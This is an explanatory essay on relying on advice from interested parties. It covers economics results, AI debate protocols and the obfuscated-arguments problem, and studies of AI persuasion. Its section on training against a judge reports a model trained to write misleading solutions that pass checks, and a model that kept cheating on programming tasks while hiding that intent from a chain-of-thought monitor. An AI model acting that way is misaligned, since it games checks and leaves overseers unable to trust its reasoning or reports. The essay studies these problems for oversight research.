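*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can depend on information from parties with a stake in the decision. Milgrom's earlier result suggests that a well-informed and sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing parties. For a decision-maker who lacks knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and sophistication.

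The word "opposed" is important because rivals can share an interest in hiding the same fact. If two dealers are competing to sell the same make of car, neither will mention that its gearboxes fail early, but a mechanic who earns more if the buyer walks away might mention it.

Adding arguers can even leave the person they are trying to inform worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information is costly, because each party may disclose less when others are disclosing more. For example, two inspectors may each expect the other to write a tedious report on a gearbox, and it may never get written.

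### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using opposed AI systems to help people judge questions too hard for them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how two AI debaters break a claim into smaller claims until they reach one a person can check. In the paper's example, one AI system has written a large change to a computer program and the other has to find faults in it. The critic says that a function gives the wrong result. The writer cites the documentation of a library the function uses, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can quickly check which version is in use without understanding the whole change.

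The critic's last reply is an undercutting defeater. The writer's statement about the documentation was true but incomplete, and a step-checker might have passed it. Debate gives one system a reason to look for such omissions, so the grader doesn't have to think of them all. But debate can reveal only information that at least one debater has, and two copies of the same model may well have the same gaps.

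Experiments give some reason for optimism. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. These questions had known answers that the debaters could find in the text, which makes them easier to settle than most disputes.

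Debate also has a serious weakness that researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method would let him find its factors in a reasonable time. If the rules require him to point to the false claim, he will probably lose.

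Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find it. In their protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for which of them are true, separately and together.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.
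5. Alice earns more the further Bob's probabilities were off in the direction she said.

Bob can now say that each of the ten claims has a 90 percent chance of being true, and that there is no chance all ten are true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 10 points. If she divides that range into ten in the same way, the error falls to about 1 point. Alice earns very little because she can't find the false claim either.

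### Soundness as a property of a procedure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that their protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. Soundness means that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power. "Soundness" here describes the procedure rather than any particular argument in a debate, and means roughly that false claims should rarely win. Similarly, a medical test with a low rate of false positives can still be wrong about a particular patient.

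An argument is suitable if it isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of changing, even if the flaws tend to occur together. A chain of ten premises that must all be true has ρ = 10, so a 1 percent chance of error in each premise could give the conclusion up to a 10 percent chance of changing.

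The condition suits inductive arguments that draw on many separate pieces of evidence. But some correct arguments are unstable, and the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This is reasonable if accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one. Soundness doesn't depend on the condition, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

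The guarantee may be expensive to use. On a scale from −1 to 1, an honest prover whose argument has d levels earns on average at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is only 1/256. A prover who is right about half the questions can earn at most about half as much, plus an error term. The protocol can tell the two apart only if the error term is very small, and the bound on Bob's computation grows with the inverse square of that term. The proof also assumes that the person's judgement at the last step is correct. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, a mistake that three of its authors found and fixed. The protocol is so far a theoretical result, and we don't yet know how well language models would play it.

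### Training a model to satisfy a judge

Debate uses the judge's verdict to train the debaters. More often, developers train a single model to write answers that a judge approves of. This rewards good arguments, but also bad arguments that look good to that judge. If the untrained judge that overrated bad model-written objections had been used in training, it would have rewarded a model for writing more of them.

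In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a smaller model would accept. They trained the "helpful" model to write correct solutions and the "sneaky" one to write incorrect solutions. As training went on, people who had little time to check the solutions got better at judging the helpful model's work and worse at judging the sneaky model's. So if a writer has learned what readers overlook, its text can become easier to follow without becoming easier to judge.

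Training can also teach a model what to leave out of its stated reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its chain of thought no longer showed that intent. The training had favoured text that passed the monitor, so a clean chain of thought was weaker evidence of honest work than before.

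The danger is probably greatest where nobody can check the answers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that people are bad at telling whether a conceptual clarification clarifies anything or is just satisfying to read. Rewarding a model for answers that people find helpful could then make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the two experiments, even though the researchers could check the solutions in those.

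### What persuades people

Language models are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

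Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far people changed their minds, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the limit changed the length and speed of the messages too, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the difference.

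People in the conversations mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Being convinced by an argument is therefore poor evidence that its premises are true, and even weaker evidence that it leaves nothing out.

It might still be reasonable for someone to change their mind after hearing 37 true facts they didn't know. But the persuaders had a side to argue for. If an AI system could have found 37 facts for either side, then finding 37 for this one is very weak evidence that it is right, just as almost anyone who flips a fair coin ten times can report four heads. A sensible reader would judge the facts by their strength and hardly consider their number.

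Persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted people again and found that AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no remaining effect from human persuaders. A small lasting effect could still add up for someone who consults a chatbot every day.

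### Testing how a model selects

Readers who can't see how a model chose its premises could still learn from tests how it tends to choose them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public tests of "epistemic virtue", which would measure whether models are unbiased, well calibrated and not manipulative. Some would be flip tests, in which the tester changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as which company or ideology a position belongs to, or what the user seems to believe. If the answers shift systematically, the model is biased towards one side.

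The same method could test whether a model selects facts to suit its client. Suppose we give a model one file on a used car, containing its mileage, its service history and a report of a gearbox fault. We ask it to assess the car on behalf of the seller and then, in a new session, on behalf of the buyer. If only the buyer's assessment mentions the fault, we know that the model selects facts this way, and we should read its other assessments expecting similar omissions. If both mention it, we have some reason to think that when the model doesn't mention a problem in a file, there isn't one.

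A flip test detects selective arguments only when the selection depends on the detail we changed. A model that never mentions gearboxes to anyone would pass the test, so we also have to compare its answers with the file.

Forethought also proposes a "pedantic mode", which might catch such a model. A checker lists everything a careful reader could reasonably take the model to be claiming and compares each item with the sources. "I flipped the coin and saw four heads" is true, but a careful reader could take it to mean there were only four flips, which is false. The checker would need the record of all ten flips to know this. It would also have to decide how much a careful reader would infer from what the model leaves out, since Milgrom's buyer would infer much more than most people do.
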